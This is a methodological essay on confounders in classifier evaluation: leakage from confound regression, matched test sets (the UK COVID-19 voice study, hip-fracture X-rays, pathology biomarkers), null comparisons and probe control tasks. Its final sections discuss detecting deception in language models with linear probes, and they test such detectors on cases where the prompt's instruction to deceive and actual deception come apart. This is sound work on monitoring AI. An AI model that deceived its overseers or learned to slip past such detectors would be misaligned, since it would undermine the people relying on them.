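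Suppose a feature is either 0 or 1, and its average is 0.50 among people with depression and 0.52 among people without. With a yes-or-no confounder, the regression subtracts each group's average from its members' values. The depressed people's values become −0.50 and 0.50, and the others' become −0.52 and 0.48. The groups' averages are now equal, as intended, but every value reveals which group a person belongs to. A linear model can make little use of this, but a decision tree can separate the groups perfectly with a few cut-offs. The leak carries over to new cases because the researcher must know each new person's depression status to make the correction.

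Hamdan and colleagues measured the largest possible leak by treating the label itself as the confounder and "removing" it. Using only two yes-or-no features from a set of heart-disease records, a decision tree with 117 nodes scored an AUC of 0.74 before the removal, and one with five nodes scored 0.99 after it. Across ten standard datasets, random forests improved on seven, whereas logistic regression got worse, as it should when traces of the label are removed.

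Regressing out a realistic confounder can also leak information about it into the features. Hamdan and colleagues tried to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings of 126 people. A random forest scored an AUC of 0.71 at first, 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, and 0.91 after they regressed out the depression score alone. Depression and ADHD often occur together, and in this sample the depression score had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis. The speech features were continuous, so the two-value trick doesn't explain the result. Their distributions were skewed or otherwise irregular, and subtracting a linear prediction shifted the two groups' values apart in ways that a random forest could use.

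A classifier can improve after a confounder is removed either because the correction leaks information into the features or because it removes noise that was hiding the target. To distinguish the two, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each speech feature among the participants, which destroyed any link to ADHD, and then regressed the depression score out of the shuffled values. The classifier still reached 0.84. The shuffled features contained no information about ADHD, so the regression must have added it.

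*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* also reports slightly better predictions with sex, age and education regressed out than with them left in, and attributes the difference to leakage. Shuffling is a simple test for leakage, but it can miss some cases. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, the feature was linked to the target only through the confounder, yet regressing out the confounder improved the predictions. Ordinary shuffling did not reveal the leak, because it depended on how the feature's values differed between the confounder's two groups. The researchers detected it only when they shuffled the values within each group.

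## Comparing each positive with a matched negative

Matching changes which examples the researcher compares. If the positives tend to be older than the negatives, the researcher can pair each positive with a negative of the same age and score the classifier on those pairs. Every age is then equally common in both classes, so detecting age doesn't help the classifier tell them apart. Matching subtracts nothing from the features, so it cannot cause the leak that Hamdan and colleagues found in confound regression.

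### How to build a matched test set

The researcher first lists every selection rule for each class, including unstated ones such as where and when the examples were collected, and then lists the attributes those rules affect. If the positives came from an emergency department and the negatives from a screening programme, these attributes might include the site, the date, the scanner and the patient's age. The researcher needs a record of them for every example.

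The researcher then pairs each positive with a negative that has the same values, and drops examples without a partner. Before scoring anything, the researcher checks that the two groups are similar, including on attributes left out of the matching. The usual measure is the standardised difference, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the positives average 61 years and the negatives 60, with a standard deviation of 15, the standardised difference is about 0.07. A common rule of thumb accepts anything below 0.1. A stricter check is to train a classifier on the recorded attributes alone and see whether it can still separate the classes.

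Finally, the researcher runs the original classifier on the matched set and compares its AUC with its earlier AUC. Accuracy and precision are less suitable because one-to-one matching changes the proportion of positives. As with ablation, retraining would instead test whether the classifier could have learned something else.

### Exact matches, strata and propensity scores

Exact matching requires both members of a pair to have the same value for every chosen attribute. Stratified scoring sorts the cases into groups, such as women in their forties with a cough, and computes an AUC inside each group. It can use every case in a group that contains both classes, even if one class is much larger. Both methods run short of cases as the number of attributes grows. Two recruitment channels, two genders, eight age bands and six yes-or-no questions about health allow 2 × 2 × 8 × 64 = 2,048 combinations,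 and many will contain only one class or no cases.

A propensity score replaces the list of confounders with one number, the estimated chance that a case with those confounders is positive. The score comes from studies that compare treated and untreated patients. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* defines it as the probability of treatment given a patient's measured attributes. For a classifier's test set, the class label takes the place of the treatment. The researcher fits a model that predicts the label from the confounders alone, then compares positives with negatives that have similar scores.

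Among cases with a score of 30%, three in ten are positive, whether they are 70-year-olds without a cough or 30-year-olds with one. Within this group, neither age nor coughing is evidence about the class. The two members of a pair may therefore have quite different attributes. The positives and negatives have similar attributes only as groups, and only if the model that produces the score is right, so the balance check matters more than it does with exact matching.

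The most common procedure, according to *Evaluating Propensity Score Methods in a Quasi-Experimental Study*, takes each member of one group in turn and pairs it with the unused member of the other group that has the closest score. The study also tried a stricter version that required an exact match on race, which had stayed unbalanced, and limited the gap between two scores to 0.2 standard deviations. Readers often can't check such choices. Of the 171 papers examined in *Propensity-score matching analysis in COVID-19-related studies* (2024), 103 didn't report the model used to compute the score and 69 didn't report the matching procedure.

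### An AUC of 0.85 with nothing behind it

A British study of COVID-19 and voice recordings supplies real proportions for a small example. Per 1,000 participants, the numbers were as follows.

| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| At least one symptom | 334 | 175 |
| No symptoms | 13 | 478 |

Suppose a classifier can detect from sound only whether people have symptoms. If it labels everyone with a symptom as infected and everyone else as uninfected, it correctly classifies 96% of the infected and 73% of the uninfected, and its AUC is 0.85. It gives everyone in the same row of the table the same score, so its AUC within each row is exactly 0.5.

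The difference comes from how the AUC is calculated, which is by comparing pairs of one infected and one uninfected person. In 70% of pairs, only the infected person has symptoms, and the classifier ranks these correctly. In 1%, only the uninfected person has symptoms. The other 29% compare two people from the same row, and only these pairs can show whether the classifier detects any sign of infection beyond the symptoms. If it did, and its AUC within each row rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the overall AUC would rise only from 0.85 to about 0.88.

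Exact matching on symptoms keeps 175 pairs from the top row and 13 from the bottom row. Among these pairs, the rule "symptoms mean infected" correctly classifies about 93% of the infected and 7% of the uninfected, so its AUC is 0.5.

A matched set can also make a classifier look worse than it is if the researcher pools the strata before computing the AUC. Suppose that infection raises a classifier's score by 1 standard deviation and symptoms raise it by 3, and that half of each matched class has symptoms. Within each symptom stratum, the AUC is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. But in a quarter of pairs, an infected person without symptoms is compared with an uninfected person who has them, and the classifier ranks only 8% of those pairs correctly, which lowers the pooled AUC to 0.65. *Matching in studies of classification accuracy* therefore calls adjustment for the matched attributes essential, and *Causal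 Diagrams* gives similar advice for studies of what causes a disease.

### Detecting COVID-19 from speech and coughs

By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that a classifier could detect COVID-19 from the sound of people coughing, breathing or talking, and 44 of them reported scores above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*. They recorded 67,842 people in the UK, of whom 23,514 had a positive PCR test, the standard laboratory test for the virus. Each participant read a sentence aloud, coughed, and breathed out sharply.

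The study recruited participants through NHS Test and Trace and through REACT. Test and Trace tested people who had symptoms or had been near a case, and at first the study invited them only after a positive result. REACT was a survey that tested randomly chosen people, most of whom were well. *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (Pigoli, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first 37,018 usable submissions included 13,035 positives and 962 negatives from Test and Trace, and 164 positives and 22,857 negatives from REACT. Labelling everyone from Test and Trace positive and everyone from REACT negative would have given a balanced accuracy of 97%.

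For the matched test set, the researchers paired each infected person with an uninfected person who matched them on channel, ten-year age band, gender, cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptom at all. The table gives the AUC of a neural network pretrained on more than two million other audio clips.

| Test set | Spoken sentence | Single cough |
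|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.846 | 0.790 |
| Deliberately unfamiliar mix of places, languages and ages | 0.800 | 0.742 |
| Later recordings | 0.818 | 0.768 |
| Matched (907 pairs) | 0.619 | 0.561 |
| Matched, later recordings (2,098 pairs) | 0.621 | 0.559 |

The second and third rows show demanding tests of the kind that usually reassure people. New towns, new languages and a new season barely lowered the score, because infected participants still had symptoms far more often than uninfected ones, and only matching exposed the problem. Coppock and colleagues also scored the network within the 88 largest strata and found results consistent with 0.62 throughout, so pooling the strata does not explain the low figure.

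Some of the performance that remains after matching may still come from selection. Pigoli and colleagues gave a simple model the participants' recorded details and no audio. It scored 0.95 on a random split and 0.59 on the matched set, where a basic audio classifier scored 0.60. The classes in the matched set agree exactly on the matched attributes, so the 0.59 presumably comes from details left out of the matching, such as fever, loss of smell, or exact age within a ten-year band.

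Retraining the network on 2,599 matched pairs raised its score on the matched test set only to 0.635. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because recruitment channel may have predicted the label in the training set. Pigoli and colleagues wanted the rare combinations in the test set, so their procedure put every Test and Trace negative and every REACT positive there. If followed as written, it leaves only Test and Trace positives and REACT negatives for training. The study's preprint, by Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), does not list channel among the attributes matched for training. If the channel left any audible trace, the retrained network could have learned that instead. A network trained on both classes from both channels might do somewhat better.

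In practice, a voice test has to improve on asking people how they feel. Coppock and colleagues assembled a test set to resemble the general population, with symptoms in 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected. The audio network scored 0.733. A random forest that used only a symptom questionnaire and personal details such as age scored 0.757, and adding the network's output raised this to 0.787. On a dataset from another research group, the questionnaire scored 0.79 and the audio 0.68.

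The paper's title slightly overstates this result. Adding audio to the questionnaire improved the ranking by more than chance would explain. But when the researchers used the scores to weigh infections prevented against the burden of isolating people, neither the questionnaire alone nor the combination was better under all their assumptions.

### Predicting mutations from tissue slides

Stratified scoring is also useful when the confounder comes from biology rather than from how the examples were chosen. Doctors choose some cancer treatments based on a tumour's biomarkers, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene, and normally need a molecular test to detect them. Networks that predict a biomarker from an ordinary microscope slide would be faster and cheaper than that test. The University of Warwick's March 2026 statement, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*,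 describes a study of such networks by Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering. The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers.

BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, so a network can score well at predicting BRAF mutations by recognising MSI. The researchers checked for this by scoring networks within subgroups, such as only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy fell substantially, according to the university. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports that networks predicting MSI in colorectal cancer also did worse once the researchers separated the cases by linked molecular features.

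The university also compares the networks with tumour grade, a rating of how abnormal the tissue looks that pathologists already assign. On certain tasks the networks were just over 80% accurate, compared with about 75% for grade alone. Grade plays the same role here as the questionnaire did for COVID-19, and five points is a small improvement for a deep network. But a doctor would have both the grade and the network's answer, so the accuracy of the two together would be more useful to know.

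The link between BRAF and MSI also exists in the clinic, unlike the link that recruitment created in the voice study, so a network that relies on it may keep its average score there. It fails for patients whose tumours have one and not the other. A single AUC over all patients can hide these failures, just as 0.85 could hide a voice classifier that detected only symptoms. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the paper's warning that confusing BRAF with MSI would misguide the choice of treatment.

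### Confounders that nobody recorded

Matching balances only the attributes used to match and anything correlated with them. If infected people recorded themselves in quiet bedrooms and uninfected people in busy kitchens, a classifier trained on pairs matched by age and symptoms could still use background noise to tell the groups apart.

Coppock and colleagues tried to estimate how much of this remained. They replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person in the matched test set, but kept the "infected" label. If the classifier relied only on sounds specific to infected people, its AUC should fall to 0.5. For the basic audio classifier, it fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which suggests part of the original score came from something other than infection. The researchers call this result inconclusive, and a real sign of infection could also remain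 after the swap if it resembled ordinary hoarseness.

Researchers can make the comparison more reliable by recording more details when they collect the data, including the device, the room and the time since the test. They can then match on these details or at least check that they are balanced between the classes. A high AUC after matching on only a few attributes is weak evidence that the classifier detects the intended property, since the matching may have missed the attribute the classifier relies on.

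### Matching on a consequence of the target

Because COVID-19 causes coughing, matching on cough removes a real sign of the disease along with the effect of recruitment. Epidemiologists call this overmatching. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* explains that matching on a step between the disease and its marker makes the two groups' markers more alike, so a valid marker looks worse than it is.

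Leaving the attribute unmatched can bias the estimate even more. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* describes simulations in which matching on an attribute linked to both the exposure and the outcome biased the estimate towards no effect. Choosing controls at random produced a larger bias in the opposite direction.

Sometimes nobody knows whether an attribute is a confounder or a step in the causal path to the outcome. In *Screening for Preterm Birth*, researchers looking for chemical markers of early labour had one set of controls matched on age and another matched on age and body mass index. The role of body mass index was in dispute, so they searched for markers using only the set matched on age alone.

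In the voice study, Coppock and colleagues overmatched deliberately. People can report their own coughs, so the researchers wanted to know what a recording adds to those reports. The matched score of 0.619 measures that addition, not how well audio detects COVID-19. *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* warns that this kind of matching biases estimates of how well a marker predicts disease.

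In the general-population test set, symptoms are about as common in each class as they are outside the study, instead of equally common in both. The drop from 0.846 to 0.733 therefore roughly reflects recruitment, and the further drop to 0.619 reflects signs of illness that are real but easy to report. This split is approximate, partly because the networks had different training sets. The researchers describe balancing this test set by age, gender and symptoms but not by channel, so 0.733 may still be too high.

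Matching on tumour grade has the same problem. If a mutation makes tissue grow in a more disordered way, it raises the grade, so comparing tumours only within a grade discards part of the mutation's real effect. That is acceptable for judging what a network adds to a pathologist's report, but not for judging whether the slide shows the mutation at all.

### Missing partners and harder cases

Of the 3,820 infected people in the voice study's main test set, only 907 could be matched with an uninfected person. Recruitment caused the shortage. Both people in a pair had to come from the same recruitment channel, so the first 37,018 submissions, which included 13,199 positives, could have yielded at most 962 pairs from Test and Trace and 164 from REACT. The matched score applies to the kinds of people who could be matched, so a researcher should report how many positives were dropped and how they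 differ from the rest. Matching one negative to several positives keeps more of the positives, but it makes the estimate noisier than the same number of separate pairs would. Pigoli and colleagues advise watching for imbalances during collection and recruiting more of whichever group is scarce. Matching can't help when the classes share no source, as in the first COVID-19 X-ray datasets.

A lower score after matching can also mean that the remaining cases are harder. A matched negative with a cough and a sore throat would be more difficult even for a detector that had learned the intended property. To help distinguish this explanation from confounding, consider a study of hip fractures, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 17,587 X-rays and scored it on increasingly well-matched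 test sets.

| Test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All 5,970 test X-rays | 0.78 |
| 416, with negatives drawn at random | 0.77 |
| 405, matched on age and gender | 0.76 |
| 416, matched on all patient attributes | 0.67 |
| 411, matched on patient and hospital attributes | 0.52 |

The second row rules out the smaller test set as the cause. Every set also contained all 207 X-rays with fractures, so the positives cannot have become harder and only the negatives changed. The network more likely did worse because it lost a cue than because the negatives were harder to read, although matching on pain or a recent fall might well select such negatives. The last drop, from 0.67 to chance, came after Badgeley and colleagues also matched on hospital attributes, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority. A scanner model has little to do with how visible a fracture is, and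 the network could identify it with an AUC of 1.00. Hospital attributes alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image did.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another group's hip-fracture network, which scored 0.99 on both a random subset and the matched one. So matching does not lower every classifier's score, although this test may have been easier because fewer attributes were available to match on.

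Where matching does change the positives, the researcher can score the matched positives against ordinary, unmatched negatives. If the AUC is still high, those positives were not unusually hard to classify. In the voice study, the share with symptoms went from 96% before matching to 93% afterwards among the infected, and from 27% to 93% among the uninfected, so here too matching mainly changed the negatives. The researcher can then check whether anyone can tell the matched cases apart, for example by having a radiologist read the matched X-rays without knowing the labels. If the radiologist does well and the classifier does not, the X-rays contained the evidence and the classifier was relying on something else.

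## Comparing arbitrary entries with each other

In a null comparison, the researcher trains the same classifier to separate two groups that do not differ in the target property, such as healthy patients from two hospitals. This removes the target property from the labels, rather than from the input as a selection-only baseline does. Matching works only on recorded attributes, but a null comparison can also detect unrecorded differences.

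If the classifier separates two groups of healthy patients almost as well as it separates the sick from the healthy, its score on the real classes is weak evidence that it detects the disease, though it may still do so. Suppose the AUC is 0.90 on the real classes, which also come from different hospitals, and 0.88 on healthy patients from the same two hospitals. If disease and hospital supply independent, normally distributed evidence, and the classifier combines them optimally, the squares of Φ⁻¹(AUC) differ by 1.64 − 1.38 = 0.26. The disease alone would then give an AUC of Φ(√0.26), or about 0.70. Subtracting one AUC from the other can therefore be misleading, because a classifier that detects the disease moderately well may show a gap of only 0.02.

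### Three ways to choose the groups

The simplest version divides one class into random halves. The halves differ only by chance, so the held-out score should be at chance. A higher score points to a fault in the procedure, such as copies of the same entry in both the training and test sets. A score at chance doesn't show whether the real classes are confounded, because both halves were selected in the same way.

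The second version splits one class by the suspected selection rule, for example into negatives that would pass the positives' filter and negatives that would fail it. The score measures how easily the classifier can learn the rule, and it may be much higher than the score the rule alone would produce on the real classes. In the example where 60% of entries are clean, separating clean negatives from unclean ones would give 100%, although the filter alone gives only 70% on the real classes. Filtering a random half of the negatives and leaving the other half unfiltered reproduces the one-sided filter and brings the score back to 70%.

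The third version compares entries from two sources while holding the target constant. It covers every difference between the sources, including unsuspected ones. It needs a class that occurs in both sources, so it can't be used when all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from the other. Researchers also have to decide what "constant" means. Healthy people at a screening clinic and people without the target disease in an emergency department are both negatives, but the second group may have many other illnesses.

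All three versions should use the same training settings and number of examples as the real classes. Otherwise a low score may only mean that the null classifier had less to learn from.

### How far above chance is far enough

Statisticians use the same procedure, called a classifier two-sample test, to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes it in five steps: label one sample 0 and the other 1, shuffle them and split them into training and test sets, train a classifier, measure its test accuracy, and calculate how often chance alone would produce an accuracy that high.

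If the samples come from one distribution, the number of right answers among n test items follows a binomial distribution with probability one half, and the accuracy has a standard error of √(0.25/n). With 2,000 balanced test items, this is 1.1 percentage points. An accuracy of 53% is then 2.7 standard errors above chance, and luck would produce a result at least that high about four times in a thousand.

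The test can also miss a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for its power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists:

power = Φ[(ε√n − z/2) / √(0.25 − ε²)]

Here ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 50%, and z is 1.645 if the researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the true accuracy is 53%, a test set of 2,000 examples gives a power of 85%, and a test set of 200 gives 21%. Moving examples from the training set to the test set makes the estimate more precise, but it may lower ε because the classifier has less to learn from.

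With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. On 50,000 test items, an accuracy of 51% is 4.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) warns against confusing a classifier's accuracy with a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the samples do not differ. Accuracy matters more than the p-value when judging a confounded dataset, because a null comparison with 51% accuracy, however small its p-value, cannot account for 90% accuracy on the real classes.

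Lopez-Paz and Oquab checked their test on groups that should not differ. When they compared conference papers on Bayesian methods with other papers on Bayesian methods, a small neural network falsely detected a difference in 0.2% of trials. It detected a difference in every trial that compared Bayesian papers with deep-learning papers.

### Shuffling the labels

The binomial formula applies to accuracy on balanced, independent test items. For an AUC, or for unequal classes, researchers can use a permutation test, as *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) does for the standard two-sample test. In one common form, they shuffle the labels among the entries, then retrain and rescore the classifier, for a total of perhaps 999 shuffled runs. If k of those runs score at least as high as the run with the original labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000.

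Shuffling all the labels breaks their link with the target and with every confounder. If the real score beats all 999 shuffled scores, the classes differ somehow, but confounded classes also pass this test easily. To test whether a classifier detects anything beyond a known confounder, the researcher can shuffle labels only among entries with the same value of that confounder. The shuffled labels then keep their link with that confounder but lose any others.

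*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this to probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. The probes predicted whether transplanting an activation from the model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning recovered the right answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, so position alone does not explain their scores.

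### Keeping related entries together

Suppose a study has 20 recordings from each of 100 healthy people, and the researcher randomly assigns 50 people to group A and 50 to group B. If the researcher then randomly assigns each recording to the training or test set, nearly everyone appears in both. A classifier can learn to recognise each voice and recall that person's group, and so score close to 100% on two groups that differ only by chance. Keeping all of a person's recordings in the same set prevents this. Excerpts from one book, or scans of one patient, also need to be kept together.

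*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* measures the effect in recordings of brain activity from people with and without major depression. When segments from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, a simple classifier had an AUC of 0.9996. When the researchers split the data by person, the AUC fell to 0.939. They also trained a classifier to recognise individuals, without using any diagnoses, and then looked up the diagnosis of the person it identified. This gave an AUC of 1.000 when they scored each person once. Recognising individuals cannot explain the 0.939, because the people in that test set were new to the classifier. A confounder shared by many of the patients, such as medication, still could.

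In a modified permutation test for this fault, the researcher shuffles diagnoses between people but keeps the same label on all of one person's recordings. This removes the link between the disease and the data but leaves the link between the person and the label. If the shuffled runs score above chance on average, the classifier must be recognising people. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* demonstrates the test on data from Parkinson's disease studies. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applied it to recordings of children's movements and confirmed that identity was inflating the study's record-by-record scores, and a classifier could identify the individual child every time.

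Related entries also make the calculated standard error too small. If 2,000 test recordings come from 100 people, and the classifier gets each person's recordings either all right or all wrong, there are only 100 independent results. The standard error is then 5 points instead of 1.1, and an accuracy of 53% could easily occur by chance.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* cautions that splitting by person is not always a valid substitute for splitting by record. The usual theory assumes that the split does not depend on the data, but a split by person does, so the training and test sets may follow different distributions. The statistical objection is fair, but a diagnostic classifier will usually be used on people who were not in its training set, and a split by person imitates that situation.

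### Which dataset did this image come from?

The best-known null comparisons treat whole datasets as the classes. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a linear classifier to identify which of 12 datasets used in object recognition an image came from, using 1,000 training images from each. The classifier was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

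Some of this was unsurprising, since some collections had more street scenes and others more single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the experiment on cars alone, cropped out of the images in five collections. Accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing. The cars that the classifier placed most confidently suggested that it was using differences that remained between the collections: one tended to show cars from the side, another had many racing cars, and in a third the cars often stood partly behind other objects.

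Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He revived the experiment with large web collections in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. A network with only 7,000 parameters identified which of three collections an image came from 72.4% of the time. Twenty researchers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. Looking through the two classes by eye is therefore a poor way to rule out a confounder.

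Liu and He also ran the random version as a control, drawing three mock datasets from a single collection. With 1,000 images in each, a network memorised which dataset each image belonged to and reached 100% accuracy on its training images, but only about 33% on held-out ones, the same as guessing. With 100,000 images in each, it failed to memorise them. On the real collections, more training images improved the held-out score. Memorisation cannot explain that result, so the collections must differ in ways that carry over to new images.

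Researchers disagree about what those differences are. Liu and He blurred the images, altered their colours and added noise, and accuracy stayed above 75% in each case. They concluded that the networks were using more than low-level traces such as compression. Saleknia and Sabokrou object in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that these changes leave one trace largely intact, the images' original size, which differs between the collections and remains detectable after resizing, as in the skin lesion audit. When they showed three trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to the collection in which that size was most common. Shrinking every real image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it cut one network's accuracy from 84.2% to 70.9%. But 70.9% is still more than twice the chance level, and shrinking also destroys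 some of the images' real detail.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by content without using the collection labels. The three groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time, and they infer that the difference in content is small. Clustering probably understates the difference, because it follows the largest variations among images, such as animals against buildings, and can miss a smaller difference between collections. In another test, they compared images with copies that an AI program had enlarged. Clustering was right 50.0% of the time, which is exactly chance, while a network trained on the labels reached 95.4%. The second figure is the relevant one for confounded classes, because an ordinary classifier also trains on labels and will use a resizing trace as readily as a difference in content.

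### The same test on text and scans

Filters can leave traces even when the source is the same. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, examined collections that companies and researchers had extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A small language model identified which of three collections a text came from 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The creators of all three had removed duplicates and low-quality pages in similar ways.

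Mansour and Heckel looked for the cue by altering the text of two of these collections, C4 and FineWeb, and retraining the classifier after each change. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten by another language model, sentence by sentence | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
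| Original wording, without line breaks or list markers | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting accounts for much of the difference, but no single change removed all of it. Two researchers who tried the task by hand averaged 63%. A classifier trained on three original collections could also identify which collection a language model had been trained on from text the model generated. Its accuracy was 89.2%, almost the same as its 89.8% on the originals. Generating new examples with a model trained on one source would therefore be unlikely to remove the traces that identify that source.

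A classifier can score low even when the traces are strong. Mansour and Heckel point out that two datasets may mix the same sources in different proportions. If one takes 60% of its text from source A and 40% from source B, and the other does the reverse, a classifier that recognises the source perfectly will still identify the right dataset only 60% of the time.

Experiments from 2026 found similar traces elsewhere. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, a network separated three collections of breast X-rays with an average AUC of 0.9998, despite identical preprocessing. Repeating the test using only X-rays of healthy breasts would rule out any contribution from differences in the mix of cancers. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* reports that a classifier could identify the source dataset of a chatbot conversation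 from the user's messages alone. Including the chatbot's replies raised accuracy to 94.2%.

### Labelled and unlabelled gamma-ray events

Comparing training examples with the deployment pool can show whether a held-out score is likely to apply to that pool. In *Search for Astrophysical Transients on Limiting Time Scales and Their Classification* (2025), Mozgunov, Pozanenko and colleagues searched about 20 years of INTEGRAL satellite data for long gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes from events such as the collapse of massive stars. They found 4,364 candidates, of which 1,935 matched an event in at least one existing catalogue. Such matches supplied the labels for training a classifier. The other 2,429 candidates had no match and formed the deployment pool.

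On the labelled events, the classifier had 91% precision and 73% recall. Mozgunov and colleagues then compared the features of the labelled and unlabelled events using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the gap between two distributions without training a classifier. The p-value was below 10⁻⁴⁰, and they warn that precision on the unlabelled events could be very different from 91%.

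Events were selected by whether they matched a catalogue entry, which probably favoured brighter events. But the test does not isolate the effect of that rule, because it did not hold the target constant. The unmatched events may include fewer bursts, which alone would lower the precision. The tiny p-value also does not measure how far the precision would fall.

Data from a second instrument, Konus-WIND, provide a partial answer. The classifier and a separate clustering method (about 79% precision on labelled events) together picked out 551 of the unmatched events as probable bursts. Konus-WIND data confirmed 16 of them and identified one as a solar flare. Konus-WIND had not detected another 131 that should have been bright enough for it to detect. Of the 148 events that could be checked, then, only 16 (11%) were confirmed as bursts. The remaining 403 were too faint to check. Bursts may be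 more common among them, because the earlier catalogue search had already removed many of the brighter ones. Mozgunov and colleagues used the 91% figure to estimate that up to 270 of the 403 are real, but the 11% confirmation rate in their own test is good reason to doubt that estimate.

### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who study language models use a related null to interpret a probe's accuracy. A probe might identify parts of speech because the model's activations represent grammar, or because the probe has memorised which tag goes with which word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this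 control task.

On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on real parts of speech, but the second could have achieved most of its score by memorising.

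*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises these controls as poor imitations of language tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. Control tasks also test something narrower than the null comparisons above do. Random tags don't reflect how the examples were chosen, so a probe with high selectivity may still depend on a confounder.

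### When the target classifier ignores the difference

Training on a null comparison rewards a classifier for finding any difference between the two groups. The classifier trained on the real classes may not use that difference, because it was equally common in both classes or because the target was easier to learn. To check, the researcher can run that classifier on the two null groups without retraining it. If it tends to score healthy patients from one hospital higher than those from the other, it responds to something that differs between the hospitals. Similar scores for both groups suggest that it does not, at least among healthy patients.

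Torralba and Efros ran a test of this kind on object detectors. They trained each detector on positives and negatives from one collection, then tested it on positives from that collection and negatives pooled from six collections. Performance fell by about 20% for three of the collections. Those detectors had learned to separate cars or people from their own collection's negatives, and they mistook some unfamiliar negatives for the target. Harder images in the other collections could also have caused part of the drop.

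## Testing lie detectors on cases where the cue and the target come apart

Torralba and Efros took their unfamiliar negatives from existing collections, so they couldn't rule out that some were harder. A researcher who can write or edit test cases can create some with the suspected cue but not the target property, and others with the property but not the cue. Bender and colleagues did this when they reversed the link between machine and disease.

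This check suits detectors of deception in language models because the most obvious cue is an instruction to be dishonest, which researchers can add to a prompt (the text given to the model) or leave out.

| | Prompt asks for deception | Prompt doesn't ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model deceives | Usual positive example | Target without the cue |
| Model doesn't deceive | Cue without the target | Usual negative example |

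Suppose the target raises a classifier's score by a, the cue raises it by b, and the score otherwise varies normally with a standard deviation of 1. On an ordinary test set, where target and cue occur together, the AUC is Φ((a + b)/√2). On the separated cases, where each example has only one of the two, it is Φ((a − b)/√2). A classifier with a = 2 and b = 1 and another with a = 1 and b = 2 both have an AUC of 0.98 on the ordinary set, but their AUCs on the separated cases are 0.76 and 0.24. An AUC below 0.5 on the separated cases means that the cue raises the score more than the target does, though the classifier may still respond to the target, as the second one does.

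The check needs both kinds of case. A detector that never raises an alarm would pass a test made up only of honest replies.

### How to train a probe to detect deception

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get score = w · h + c, where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and c a constant. Logistic regression picks the weights so that 1/(1 + e^(−score)) is close to 1 for training examples labelled deceptive and close to 0 for those labelled honest. To score a whole reply, researchers often average over its tokens. Probes are attractive because they might detect a good lie from its activations even though it reads like any other sentence.

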